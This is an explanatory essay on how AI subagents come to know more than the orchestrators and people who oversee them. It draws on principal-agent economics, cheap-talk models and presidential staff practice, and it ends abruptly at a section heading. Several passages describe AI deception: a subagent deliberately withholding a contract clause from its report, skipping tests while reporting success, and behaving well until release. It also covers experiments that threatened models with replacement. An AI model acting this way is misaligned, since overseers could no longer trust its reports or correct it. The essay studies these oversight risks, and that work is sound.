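# When AI subagents know more than the agents and people who oversee them

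## What does it mean for a subordinate to know more than its overseer?

In delegation, a subordinate does a piece of work for a principal and reports back on it. The overseer judges the work, and is often the principal but sometimes a manager or another machine in between. A subordinate who has spent a week with the files nearly always knows more about them than an overseer who reads two pages on the subject. This difference, the information gap, has always existed in offices, courts and governments, mostly without harm. It becomes an oversight problem when the overseer has little to judge the work by except the subordinate's own report.

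AI developers now build the same arrangement out of language models. A person gives a task to one AI system, which divides it, hands the parts to other AI systems, and writes up what they return. The systems at the bottom read far more than they pass on. Saying that one of them "knows" more than the system above it, or than the person at the top, means only that it has information the others lack. The oversight problem exists whether or not the model understands what it has read.

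### Agents and their context

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web search, a mailbox or a command line. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide published in September 2025 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in more detail. The model writes down a thought about where the task stands, chooses an action, receives an observation (such as search results or the contents of a file), and adds that to what it already has. It repeats these steps until it finishes the task or gets stuck.

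Apart from what it learned in training, an agent's model can draw only on its context when it acts: instructions, documents, tool results, its own earlier steps, and anything it retrieves from stored memory. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) defines an agent by three components: its model, its tools and its context. Two agents in a hierarchy may well run on the same model. They are then equally capable, and any difference in what they know about the task comes entirely from their contexts.

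An agent's context is limited in two ways. The first limit is the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. It was 200,000 tokens in the research system that Anthropic described in 2025, and windows have grown since. The second is that models become worse at recalling what is in their context as it gets longer, well before the window is full. Engineers call this context rot. Anthropic attributes it partly to the design of these models, in which every token can bear on every other. A context of 10,000 tokens contains 100 million such pairs, and one of 100,000 tokens contains 10 billion. Models are also trained on far more short texts than long ones, which adds to the problem. The decline is gradual, and it is smaller in some models than in others. A larger window mostly helps with the first limit, so an agent with plenty of room left can still lose track of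 an important detail.

### One task, from brief to answer

The usual response is to divide the reading among several agents. An orchestrator agent splits a task, delegates the parts to subagents and combines their results. Each subagent works in its own context. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working example, the research feature of the Claude chatbot. One test of the feature was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms.

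The orchestrator starts by thinking through an approach and saving its plan to stored memory, because anything beyond the window's ceiling drops out and the plan has to survive. Then it writes the briefs. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a weblog post that quotes the company's account at length, gives the required contents: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task. For the board members, a brief might assign ten companies, ask for each director's name with the page it came from, and tell the subagent to prefer company filings. The orchestrator launches three to five subagents at a time. (Early versions launched as many as fifty for simple questions.)

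A brief is a handoff, a message that passes work or findings from one agent to another. Handoffs carry limited information in both directions. According to Anthropic's developer toolkit documentation, *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent normally gets its own standing instructions, the brief, its tools and the project's general instruction file. It does not get the conversation so far or anything the orchestrator has already looked up, unless the developer uses a special kind of subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation. So the subagent may not know why the list matters, even if the user mentioned it ten minutes earlier.

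The subagent searches, reads, follows dead ends, discards most of what it finds, and returns a single final message. Everything else stays in its own context. The orchestrator reads the messages from its subagents, decides whether to request more work, and combines the results. Another agent then adds citations, and the user gets an answer. In the general toolkit, the orchestrator may summarise a subagent's report, which is already a summary, when it replies to the user.

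On the board-member question, a team of agents succeeded where a single agent searching step by step failed. Across Anthropic's internal tests, the team outperformed the single agent by 90.2%, while using about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. These figures concern the company's own product and models from 2025, so the numbers are dated. A more telling result comes from a related analysis of a public test of hard web searches, in which the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain comes from reading more. In a hierarchy the subagents do this extra reading, which improves the answers but also widens the gap between what they know and what the orchestrator knows.

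Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted on similar grounds that such teams would become nearly universal. The research group thought their use would be limited on tasks whose parts need a lot of shared context, but that most economically relevant work could be done without it.

### Why developers want the gap

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) argues that the real value of subagents is what they keep out of the orchestrator's context, rather than the speed and coverage usually cited. Rahul Garg, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, was reworking a program in July 2026 with four subagents running when the orchestrator suggested checking on them. He agreed, and the tool returned the full raw transcript of a subagent's work, tens of thousands of tokens long, instead of a short status line. A second check did the same. Fetching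 a transcript costs money once, but the text stayed in the orchestrator's context, and every later step had to process it, useful or not.

He acknowledges that his evidence is thin. He had no record of tokens per call, and the claim that the transcripts were the largest cost of the session came from the orchestrator, which he had asked to criticise its own decisions. This is a small example of the same problem, since he learned what had gone wrong from the agent that had got it wrong. He also says his view of what subagents are for is a belief he hasn't measured.

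Garg responded with a short list of standing rules, one of which is that the orchestrator should not fetch a full transcript to answer a lightweight question. This seems right as engineering, but it also discourages the orchestrator from checking the report against the transcript. The orchestrator may still open the transcript when the question is serious, though it usually has only the report to judge whether the question is serious.

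According to Anthropic, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens or more, and often returns a report of 1,000 to 2,000. Suppose an orchestrator sends out eight subagents, each of which reads 120,000 tokens and returns 1,500. Together they read 960,000 tokens, and the orchestrator receives 12,000, or 1.25% of that amount. If it then writes the user a 600-token answer, the user receives about 0.06% of the amount the subagents read.

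These percentages measure volume, not relevance. If the missing 98.75% consists of navigation menus, duplicate pages and dead ends, nothing useful has been lost. Some of the reading also overlaps. In Garg's session, two subagents each worked through much of the same surrounding code before they could begin. But a 30-token sentence recording that a director resigned last week makes up about 0.003% of the material, and without it the list of directors is wrong. A ratio of 1.25% is compatible with both a perfect report and a useless one, but it does indicate how little information the orchestrator has for telling which it received. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI reports actually drop.

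The case for delegation depends on someone being able to specify in advance what the subagent should return. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes an easy case, in which a customer-service agent needs to know about an order. A subagent reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history and returns the 50 to 100 that matter, such as the status and purchase date. The guide recommends separate contexts mainly for jobs like this one, with clear criteria for what to extract. But when the job is "Find out whether anything is wrong with this company," nobody can list the relevant facts beforehand, so the subagent decides what counts as relevant.

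The guide also reports that teams who split work across several specialised agents lost context at each handoff, which it compares to the children's game of telephone. In a lecture slide from UT Austin, source links, qualifiers and open questions disappear first as summaries are themselves summarised, while the conclusion survives. The slide is a teaching diagram and isn't based on data. If it is roughly right, repeated summarising removes the information an overseer would need to doubt the conclusion.

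### Below an orchestrator, or in front of a person

Another agent oversees each of the subagents described so far. That agent has its own tools, so it could in principle open the files itself or send a second subagent to repeat the work, though it seldom does. The developer can check too, because Anthropic's toolkit labels the messages that come from inside a subagent's context and a program can log them.

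A personal agent, by contrast, sits between one person and more or less everything else. OpenAI's Dots are a current example. The company launched them in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts its user connects. The Japanese version of the launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), says that Dots are compatible with more than 4,000 apps, and that each one has a cloud computer and can work around the clock.

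In one use that OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises, the Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user makes the decision, but learns from the Dot about the new price, the policy, and the fact that there is a decision to make. The user hears nothing about the bills and letters that the Dot judged not worth mentioning.

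People can still open their own mailboxes. In *OpenAI's Dots*, an account of the first days with one, Voorhees (2026) found that his Dot asked permission before using each new tool. This permission controls which sources the agent can reach, but not what it reports from them. His dealings with the Dot were all in one long conversation that he could not search, so even its past reports were awkward to go back to. When a project outgrew that conversation, he moved it to separate threads in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and left the Dot to manage them. In that arrangement, the person relies on the Dot's reports about work that the Dot itself follows through the agents below it.

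A personal agent's knowledge advantage grows over time. Garg describes subagents as disposable, and most of what they learned is lost when they are discarded. A personal agent has stored memory, which Zhu and colleagues define as information that persists outside the context window between sessions and is retrieved when a task needs it. OpenAI tells users that the longer they work with a Dot, the more it learns about their preferences, ways of thinking and the quality of work they expect.

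Suppose an agent reads 100 messages a day and mentions five to the person overseeing it. The share it passes on stays at 5%, but after 90 days the agent has read 8,550 messages that the person has not, and it can use whatever it kept from earlier messages to interpret each new one. The person cannot easily ask about events they never heard of.

Long-running agents compress their own history to save space, which can introduce errors into their memory. Zhu and colleagues warn that these errors are silent, build on one another, and cannot be repaired once the original text is gone. An agent may therefore act on a distorted record, and its user is even less able than the agent to notice. The system built by Zhu and colleagues keeps part of its accumulated knowledge in plain text files that the user can correct, which narrows the gap between what the agent and the user know if the user reads them.

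The White House chief of staff is probably the human version of this position that scholars have studied longest. The chief of staff runs the president's schedule, staff and paperwork, and so has a large say in who gets a meeting, which memoranda reach the president, and how much those memoranda are shortened first. Presidents want this for much the same reason that Garg wants subagents. Nobody can read everything the American government writes in a day, and a president who tried would probably make worse decisions. The president keeps the formal right to decide, and economists have built formal models of how much real control comes with such a right. The parallel with subagents is loose in places, because a chief of staff has a career and a reputation to protect, and works among rivals who may go to the president or a newspaper themselves.

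### Three causes of failure

Suppose a company asks an orchestrator whether to renew a software contract, and a subagent reads the contract. A clause on page 40 lets the supplier double the price after a year. The company renews, and a year later it pays double. This failure could have happened in three different ways that would look the same to the company.

In a **good-faith loss**, nothing in the process was aimed at keeping the clause from anyone. It fell out when the subagent cut its findings to 1,500 tokens, got lost in a long context, or seemed irrelevant because the brief asked only about quality of service. Such losses are common in ordinary engineering. Willison quotes a passage about human testers at Anthropic who noticed that early research agents kept choosing pages written to rank well in search engines over better sources such as academic papers. Garg found that his subagents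 had been working without the coding guidance he had switched on for the orchestrator, because he had assumed it would carry over.

**Deliberate withholding.** The subagent had the clause and treated it as relevant in its working, but left it out because mentioning it would have interfered with something else, such as having the task count as finished. Purpose is hard to establish even in people. In a model, good evidence would be written reasoning in which it considers the clause and decides to omit it, or an omission that appears or disappears when only the incentive changes.

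**The overseer may misjudge the report.** The orchestrator may have overlooked the report's mention of the clause, or accepted its mistaken description of the price as fixed without opening the contract. Overseers can also distrust a sound report and throw away good work.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A longer report, or a copy of the original document, may restore a clause that a summary dropped by accident. But a subordinate that is deliberately withholding information can fill a longer report with other material, and an overseer who cannot tell a good report from a bad one may do worse with more to read.

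To find the cause, an investigator has to compare what the subordinate had in its context with what it reported, and then with what the overseer concluded. If the clause appears in the report but the decision ignores it, the overseer is at fault. If the clause was in the context but not in the report, the comparison alone cannot show whether the subordinate left it out by accident or on purpose, and the investigator has to examine the subordinate's reasoning or repeat the task under different incentives. With AI agents, a researcher can do this fairly easily by saving every context and rerunning the task with one thing changed, whereas historians of the presidency have to work from whatever memoranda and recollections survive.

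## Why does an information gap move the real decision downward?

A company's board can turn down any proposal its managers bring, and the user of a personal agent can decline any purchase the agent suggests, but they may not control the outcome. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. They observe that top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects, and that a country's president effectively controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. Their model explains how someone can have formal authority without real authority even when nobody breaks a rule or lies.

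### Approving what one cannot judge

In the model, a principal and a subordinate face at least three possible projects, which look identical at the start. One would earn the principal the most. One, possibly the same one, would suit the subordinate best, perhaps because it is easier to carry out or better for his career. At least one is so bad that anyone who couldn't tell the projects apart would rather do nothing. Both sides then spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The principal learns everything with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, and the same is true of the subordinate with probability e.

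An informed principal picks her own favourite project and can ignore the subordinate, but an uninformed one must respond to a proposal she cannot judge. She knows the subordinate has proposed the project he likes best. She approves it anyway, because on average it still earns her some share of what her own favourite would have earned (α in Aghion and Tirole's notation), whereas a project picked blind could be disastrous. The subordinate therefore decides, in effect, whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

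Suppose a busy principal is informed with probability E = 0.1 and a diligent subordinate with probability e = 0.9. The subordinate effectively decides with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though the principal always keeps the formal right to decide. She makes her own choice 10% of the time, and in the remaining 9% neither of them is informed and nothing happens. A larger conflict of aims makes the proposals she approves worse for her, but it doesn't change the 81% as long as those proposals are still better for her than doing nothing.

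In the model, closer supervision reduces the subordinate's effort to learn. That effort benefits him only when the principal is uninformed, because an informed principal either overrides him or would have chosen the same project anyway. He therefore works until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − E)b, where E is the probability that the principal is informed and b is what his favourite project is worth to him. Closer supervision raises E, which lowers that amount, so he does less. The principal likewise investigates less when the subordinate works harder or shares more of her aims.

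Suppose, for illustration, that the subordinate's best response is e = 1 − E, and that his favourite project is worth 80% as much to the principal as her own favourite. The last column gives the principal's expected earnings as a share of the most she could earn, before subtracting the cost of her time.

| | Principal chooses | Subordinate in effect chooses | Neither knows | Value to principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
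| Light supervision (E = 0.1, e = 0.9) | 10% | 81% | 9% | 75% |
| Closer supervision if effort stayed the same (E = 0.5, e = 0.9) | 50% | 45% | 5% | 86% |
| Closer supervision once effort falls (E = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 25% | 25% | 70% |

She gains control but earns less. If her subordinate were less trustworthy, with a favourite worth only 60% of hers, the same change would raise her earnings from 59% to 65%, so closer supervision can still be the right choice.

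Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from ordinary monitoring. When both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzling or cheating on taxes, more checking makes the subordinate behave better. The perverse effect arises when the subordinate has to discover what the good options are. An orchestrator that checks whether a subagent deleted files it shouldn't have touched is monitoring, whereas one that asks a subagent to find out whether anything is wrong with a company has delegated a search.

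E can fall without anyone intending it. A principal with many subordinates has less time for each. Aghion and Tirole show that the best size for an organisation in their model always leaves her overloaded. If the others' behaviour stayed fixed, the last person she hires would contribute less than the attention he takes up is worth. The overload is still worthwhile because it convinces subordinates that she really will leave them alone. A promise to spend the time on leisure would not convince them, because she could always return to work. Urgency also lowers E. If the project loses value with time, she cuts her investigation short, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without checking.

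The subordinate may also know something that would make it easier for the principal to investigate. If he shares it, she is more likely to become informed and choose for herself. When she does, he gets a fraction β of his best outcome but gives up a chance e of getting all of it. He gains from sharing only if β is greater than e, so he has less reason to share when he is better informed. At e = 0.9, for example, he would have to expect the principal's choice to give him more than 90% of what his own would.

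Not all of this applies to every case of delegation. The uninformed principal's authority is completely empty only because of the payoffs Aghion and Tirole chose, as they acknowledge. If some projects would harm her and the subordinate has evidence she can verify, her veto has some value, because she can withhold approval until he shows that his proposal isn't harmful. Aghion and Tirole also had little systematic evidence on real authority in practice. One measure they propose is how often superiors overrule subordinates, but it has to allow for proposals that subordinates never made because they expected a refusal.

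### What a biased report can still convey

In that model the subordinate either proposes a project or admits that he knows nothing. But most reports are about matters of degree, like how large a budget should be or how serious a fault is, and a subordinate with even a mild preference can slant them. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such a subordinate ends up reporting only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

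*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at MIT, sets out a simple version. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, such as the budget a project needs, and every value is equally likely. The subordinate knows the number and sends a message to the principal, who sees only the message and sets the budget. Her loss is the square of the distance between the budget and the truth. The subordinate wants the budget to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount b, and his loss is the square of the distance from that higher target. He can send any message without penalty, and she cannot check it, but she knows b.

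Let b be 0.1, so a subordinate who sees 0.3 wants a budget of 0.4. If the principal believed exact figures, he would report 0.4 and get it. She can work this out, so she wouldn't believe an exact figure. She can believe a cruder report, in which he says only "low" or "high" and the dividing line is at 0.3. On hearing "low" she chooses the middle of the low range, 0.15, and on hearing "high" she chooses 0.65. A subordinate who sees exactly 0.3 is indifferent, because both budgets are 0.25 away from the 0.4 he wants. Anyone who sees a lower number prefers to say "low" and anyone who sees a higher one prefers to say "high", so he has no reason to lie and she can believe him.

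A third message would not be credible. In this version of the model, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4. Two ranges, with lengths 0.3 and 0.7, fit exactly between 0 and 1. Three would not fit, because even if the lowest had no length, the other two would be 0.4 and 0.8 long.

The subordinate's report removes 63% of the principal's uncertainty about the truth, measured as a variance. With no message, the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. Within a range of length L it is L²/12, and weighting the two ranges by how often they occur gives (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The subordinate can't convey the rest because she wouldn't believe a more precise report, and the vagueness hurts him as much as it hurts her. His expected loss is the same 0.031 plus b², which is 0.01, so both would be better off if he could credibly tell her more.

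If the principal instead lets the subordinate decide, he chooses the truth plus 0.1 every time, and her loss is 0.1² = 0.01, about a third of her loss when she decided using his report. In this example, she does better to let a biased expert decide than to decide on his advice. Ignoring him and setting the budget blind would be better than delegating only if his bias exceeded about 0.29. But delegating works only if she doesn't adjust his choice. If she subtracted 0.1 from his chosen budget, he would start adding 0.2.

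Many requests to an overseer can only be approved or rejected, and in these cases the right to decide can become a formality. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, found that when an uninformed principal takes advice on whether to accept a project, and the adviser's bias is small, the result is equivalent to delegating the decision to the adviser. A personal agent that asks its user to approve a refund request is in much the same position as the adviser. If the principal has some information of her own, keeping the decision and taking advice works better than delegating. Having another source of knowledge protects her, whatever form the approval procedure takes.

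The Crawford and Sobel result still holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that these range-by-range reports exist and had to supply a correct one. The theorem rests on the narrow assumptions that the truth lies on a single scale, both sides know the bias, and the subordinate cannot attach a verifiable document. The model also always has an outcome in which the principal ignores every message and the subordinate, knowing this, says nothing useful.

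The smooth scale matters. In Wolitzky's example, there are only four possible truths, spaced a quarter apart. Complete honesty is then possible with a bias of 0.1, because the smallest available lie would overshoot the subordinate's target by 0.15, while the truth misses it by only 0.1. A slightly biased subordinate may therefore answer more truthfully when a brief asks for one of four clearly separated grades than when it asks for a score out of a hundred.

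The subordinate in these examples also gets his information without effort. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, studied a subordinate who must work to get it, and found that he passes on everything he has gathered, because he gains nothing by working for detail that he would then have to blur. A principal with such a subordinate should worry about what the subordinate didn't look into, because the report will include everything he learned, but he may not have learned much.

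### Putting someone in between

*Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) extends the theory to chains in which the message must pass through intermediaries with their own aims. If everyone follows a fixed rule for what to say, the intermediaries cannot improve the flow of information, and their order in the chain makes no difference.

Take the two-message case again, with an intermediary who hears "low" or "high" and tells the principal one or the other. On hearing "low", the intermediary expects the truth to be 0.15. If he wants the budget to exceed the truth by less than 0.25, he prefers 0.15 to 0.65 and passes the message on faithfully. Beyond 0.25 he would rather say "high" whatever he has heard. *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) uses an intermediary with a bias of 0.8. No "low" message gets past him, the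 principal learns nothing, and her uncertainty returns to 0.083. The subordinate at the bottom has reported as truthfully as before. (Two such intermediaries side by side can restore the information, because the principal can punish a disagreement between them.)

An orchestrator that runs on the same AI model as its subagent may well share the subagent's leanings. If both lean by 0.1 in this mathematical model, the orchestrator relays the two messages unchanged, and the person at the top learns exactly as much as they would have from the subagent directly.

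When an intermediary sometimes relays a message wrongly, at random, the result can reverse. Suppose the subordinate's bias is 0.3, which is too large for him to say anything credible to the principal directly. Put between them an intermediary who wants budgets 0.1 lower than the truth. Under the formulas that Ambrus and colleagues derive, a useful exchange is then possible. The subordinate says "low" when the true figure is below 0.2 and "high" when it is above, and the intermediary changes "high" to "low" 37.5% of the time. The principal sets a budget of 0.4 or 0.6, and her uncertainty falls from 0.083 to about 0.073. Because some "low" messages began as "high", she responds to "low" with a larger budget than she otherwise would, so the subordinate is willing to say it when it is true. The gain is small and needs an exact rate of error, which makes it a poor basis for designing an office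 or an agent system. Ambrus and colleagues respond to the objection that the setup is artificial by arguing that slight uncertainty about the intermediary's preferences would produce nearly the same behaviour without deliberate randomising. The example shows that adding a go-between can sometimes increase the information that reaches the principal.

### Loss without any conflict of aims

Information is lost even when everyone in a chain wants the same thing, because a report is shorter than the material behind it. James March and Herbert Simon described the main mechanism in *Organizations* (1958) and called it uncertainty absorption: someone draws an inference from evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence. For example, a credit analyst reads forty pages of accounts and writes "sound". The lender can't recover the analyst's doubts from that word, and has to judge the analyst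 instead of the accounts. March and Simon concluded that where this absorption happens affects who has influence in the organisation. Here the analyst gains some of the lender's real authority without wanting it, and perhaps without noticing.

Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), argued that distortion builds up as reports move up a hierarchy. They blamed much of it on officials who slant reports in their own favour, but honest omissions compound in the same way. If a caveat has a 0.8 probability of surviving each handoff, its probability of surviving three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. To raise that to 0.9, each handoff would have to preserve the caveat with a probability of about 0.97.

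That calculation treats the handoffs as independent, and they may not be. If every agent in the chain has the same sense of what matters, caveats that survive the first summary will tend to survive the later ones too, and the share that survives the whole chain could stay close to 0.8. The missing fifth would then be a type of caveat that these agents always drop. That seems worse than random loss in at least one way, because repeating the task with the same agents would never bring it back.

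Each handoff also makes it less safe to assume that a problem doesn't exist because the report doesn't mention it. In the earlier software contract example, the supplier may double the price after a year. If one contract in five contains such a clause and the subagent always spots it, a report that mentions no clause leaves about a 5% chance that there is one after one handoff, and about an 11% chance after three independent handoffs. The two reports could be word for word the same, so an overseer can draw the right conclusion only by knowing how many times the findings were summarized and how much each summary tends to leave out.

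*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) models a team of AI agents as a network. Evidence enters the network, messages pass from one agent to the next without looping back, and the last agent acts on what reaches it. The paper's basic theorem is that no such network can beat a single ideal decision maker who sees all the same evidence, because messages can rearrange or drop what the evidence implies about the right answer but cannot add to it.

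They also show how to measure the loss by comparing two lists of probabilities for the possible answers: the ideal decision maker's, and those that someone could justify from the final message. If the system is scored on the squared error of its probabilities, the loss is exactly the average squared distance between the two lists. Under another common score, based on logarithms, the losses at each link in a chain add up, and none can be negative. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to the loss, because a long chain loses nothing if it preserves the probabilities, while a single bad summary can lose nearly everything.

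Ao and colleagues tested the idea on 200 four-way multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini, working alone, answered 90.7% correctly. When the question passed through a chain and only the first agent saw it, accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, which is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A reasoning model, o4-mini, fell from 89.9% to 37.0% with three. These conditions were harsh. In the three-agent chain, the instructions told the first agent to write a few paragraphs of analysis without answering the question, and the later agents had to work from that. A real orchestrator usually knows the question, because it wrote the brief. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a relay can lose information than of how much an ordinary relay loses.

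When the agents passed on four probabilities instead of prose, accuracy after three stages was 75.2%, against 58.1% for prose on the same smaller set of 50 questions. The format probably explains part of the difference. But an agent that reports probabilities for A, B, C and D has more or less answered the question, which the first agent in the prose chain was not allowed to do. A comparison between questions is more convincing. Accuracy fell most on questions where the three-agent chain's final probabilities had moved furthest from those of an agent that saw the question, with a correlation of 0.72.

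The gains that Anthropic measured for its research teams are consistent with this, because those subagents read pages that no one else in the system had read. The theorem also compares a network with an ideal reader of the same evidence, and a real model with a very long context is not ideal. Ao and colleagues distinguish adding an agent from adding information. Access to a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7% on questions about 200 fictional entities, but access to Wikipedia did not raise accuracy on the general-knowledge questions. By the same reasoning, an agent that only rereads a report to criticise it is limited to what the report contains, whereas an agent that runs a test or opens the source can go beyond it.

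Their rule for calling in a person shows how an information gap can disable a safeguard. The system should escalate a case when the expected loss from deciding automatically is greater than the cost of human review, but it can estimate that loss only from the information that reaches the final stage. In the contract example, a final agent that knows how much information its chain loses will estimate an 11% risk and may well escalate, while one that takes the clean report at face value will see no risk and renew the contract.

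### Whether an AI agent has interests of its own

Economists call delegation with hidden information and conflicting aims a principal-agent problem. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that AI hierarchies fit this description, whether the supervisor is a person or another model. They trace the hidden information to three sources. Each subagent works in a limited context that the supervisor doesn't share. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will do from its parameters, the learned numbers that govern its behaviour. And a model's reasoning may stay hidden, or may reach the supervisor only as a selective account made up afterwards. A supervisor could ask to see more, but a person might need longer to check the work than to do it, and a supervising model could fill its context before reading everything.

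Rauba and colleagues take the rest of their framework from two textbook problems in economics. An employee who slacks off when the boss isn't looking takes a hidden action, which economists call moral hazard. The seller of a bad used car hides its quality, or "type", which leads to adverse selection. A subagent that skips the tests and reports success would be taking a hidden action. A model that behaves well until its developer releases it, then pursues other aims, would be hiding its type. Better monitoring and rewards for results address hidden action, while hidden types call for screening before anyone relies on the agent. Rauba and colleagues think that much of the vocabulary for scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue aims that conflict with their instructions, gives new names to these old problems. They admit that the distinction between hidden action and hidden type is blurrier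 for AI, because it isn't clear what a contract with a model would be. They suggest treating public release as the start of the contract.

They answer three objections, with mixed success. One is that even people don't behave like the calculating agents of economic theory, so there is little reason to expect language models to. They reply that rationality is a useful simplification, and that it may fit language models better than people because developers explicitly train models to optimise an objective. But a model trained this way may not pursue an objective itself. Training adjusts a model towards whatever scored well, and the result may be a habit that the model follows whether or not it serves any goal. A model trained on thousands of approved reports might write in a reassuring tone purely out of habit.

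Rauba and colleagues give two replies to another objection, that better technology will let supervisors see everything their subagents do. They doubt that anyone will be able to interpret all of a model's internal computation. Their simpler and stronger reply is that there would be little reason to delegate if watching everything took no effort. Garg's experience supports this, since he delegated partly to keep his subagents' transcripts away from the orchestrator.

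Critics might also say that the economists' remedies won't work on machines. Rauba and colleagues respond that a designer can still restrict what agents can do and give them incentives to do it well. The restrictions are easy to apply to machines, but the incentives are harder. In their example, a mine owner who cannot see how hard a miner works pays a $100 bonus for finding gold. The miner works harder, the chance of a find rises from one in three to two in three, and the owner's expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433. The scheme depends on the miner wanting the money. A subagent that stops existing when it returns its report has no obvious use for a bonus, and a reward during training changes a model's later behaviour without the model necessarily seeking the reward.

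The argument that scheming is a rational response to weak oversight also assumes that the subagent already has a conflicting objective and knows about the oversight. The conclusion is plausible under those assumptions, but experiments are needed to show whether they hold for a given model. Most of the experiments that Rauba and colleagues cite created the conflict on purpose, for instance by threatening a model with replacement.

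Only some of these models' results depend on a self-interested subordinate. Aghion and Tirole's (1 − E)e does not. It requires an overseer who lacks the facts and would rather accept a proposal than do nothing, which describes an orchestrator reading a subagent's report. Their warning about supervision does depend on self-interest, because it applies to a subordinate who stops trying when they expect to be overruled. Most subagents get a brief and a token limit, and they need not be told how often the orchestrator will check their work. Closer checking should therefore reduce effort less in AI agents than in people, unless training has taught a model to work less on tasks that someone else will redo. Caveats can also be lost along a chain of agents even when none of the agents has interests of its own.

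The Crawford and Sobel result depends most on the subordinate's motive. Suppose a model overstates every number by 0.1 out of habit. An overseer who knows this can subtract 0.1 and recover the exact truth, a correction Downs called counter-biasing. A strategic subordinate with the same bias would respond to her correction by exaggerating more, so she can learn only whether the number is "low" or "high". Her uncertainty is therefore zero in the first case and 0.031 in the second. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by telling the model that its overseer will correct for the bias and checking whether the bias grows.

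## How have presidents' staffs filtered what reached them?

The White House chief of staff and the staff secretary share control of what reaches the president, with the staff secretary handling the paper that goes in and out of the Oval Office. The White House Transition Project, a nonpartisan group of political scientists, interviews people who have held these jobs and writes up their advice for newcomers.

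In *The Office of the Staff Secretary* (Tenpas and Hult, 2024), Jerry Jones, who was staff secretary under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, explains how the office handles a presidential decision. The domestic policy staff sends the staff secretary a paper that sets out four or five choices. He decides who else should see it, sends it to the budget office, the economic advisers and anyone else with a stake, and gives them about two days to reply. Then he writes a cover note that lists whom he asked and what each of them recommends. The president chooses, and the staff secretary passes the decision back to the office that will carry it out. Jones said that the staff secretary has "almost total authority" over who gets to comment.

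Somebody also has to check whether the president's requests were followed up. Jon Huntsman, another of Nixon's staff secretaries, had at most 48 hours to act on each question Nixon wrote on his yellow pads, and he chased anyone who hadn't answered. Bill Clinton's staff considered a serious tracking system but decided it would take too much time. They trusted senior advisers to answer the president's questions without reminders, and one of them conceded that some things were missed.

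### How the filter works

The chief of staff decides who gets an appointment and tries to learn what the visitor said. *The Office of the Chief of Staff*, by Cohen and Walcott, reports that under George H. W. Bush an aide sat in on meetings unless the schedule marked them private, and that Ronald Reagan told his staff whenever he had met someone alone. The chief of staff therefore knows roughly what the president has heard, but the president has no list of the people and papers that the chief of staff turned away.

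Staff usually shorten the papers that reach the president. Nixon hated decision memoranda longer than a page, Jones recalled, and the staff secretary could add only a few sentences on top. Another former staff secretary described condensing six or seven pages to one six-by-nine sheet. That is roughly a tenth of the original by area, and subagents usually cut much more. The full memorandum also stayed attached, so a president who doubted the summary could check it against the original.

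The wording of the options matters at least as much as their length. John Tuck, a deputy chief of staff under Reagan, said all the fights were over how a decision memorandum described the choices. James Cicconi, staff secretary to the elder Bush, had advisers send their comments to his office as well as to the memorandum's author. If the author had ignored a comment, Cicconi asked why, and he could overrule the author if the answer didn't satisfy him. This check works because the staff secretary sees the comments before the author has summarised them.

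Staff also filter by choosing when a president sees a paper, which is harder for him to notice. Cicconi once held a long paper on Middle East strategy until the weekend, because he had learned that Bush read such papers more carefully on the porch at Camp David, and it came back covered in notes. His successor Phillip Brady said that during the Gulf War he would not have forwarded "think pieces" on less pressing subjects, however unhappy their authors were. Both choices seem sensible, but a president can't object to the delay of a paper he doesn't know exists, and some papers lose their value when they are delayed.

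Aides also settle many matters before the president sees them. Leon Panetta, one of Clinton's chiefs of staff, made many decisions himself and briefed Clinton on the important ones. Tuck's colleagues tried to reach a consensus so that disagreements would not "spill up to the president". This saves time, but a recommendation that three departments bargained over for a month can look the same as one that everyone agreed on from the start. The president then doesn't learn that the question was close.

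### Adams, Haldeman and Regan

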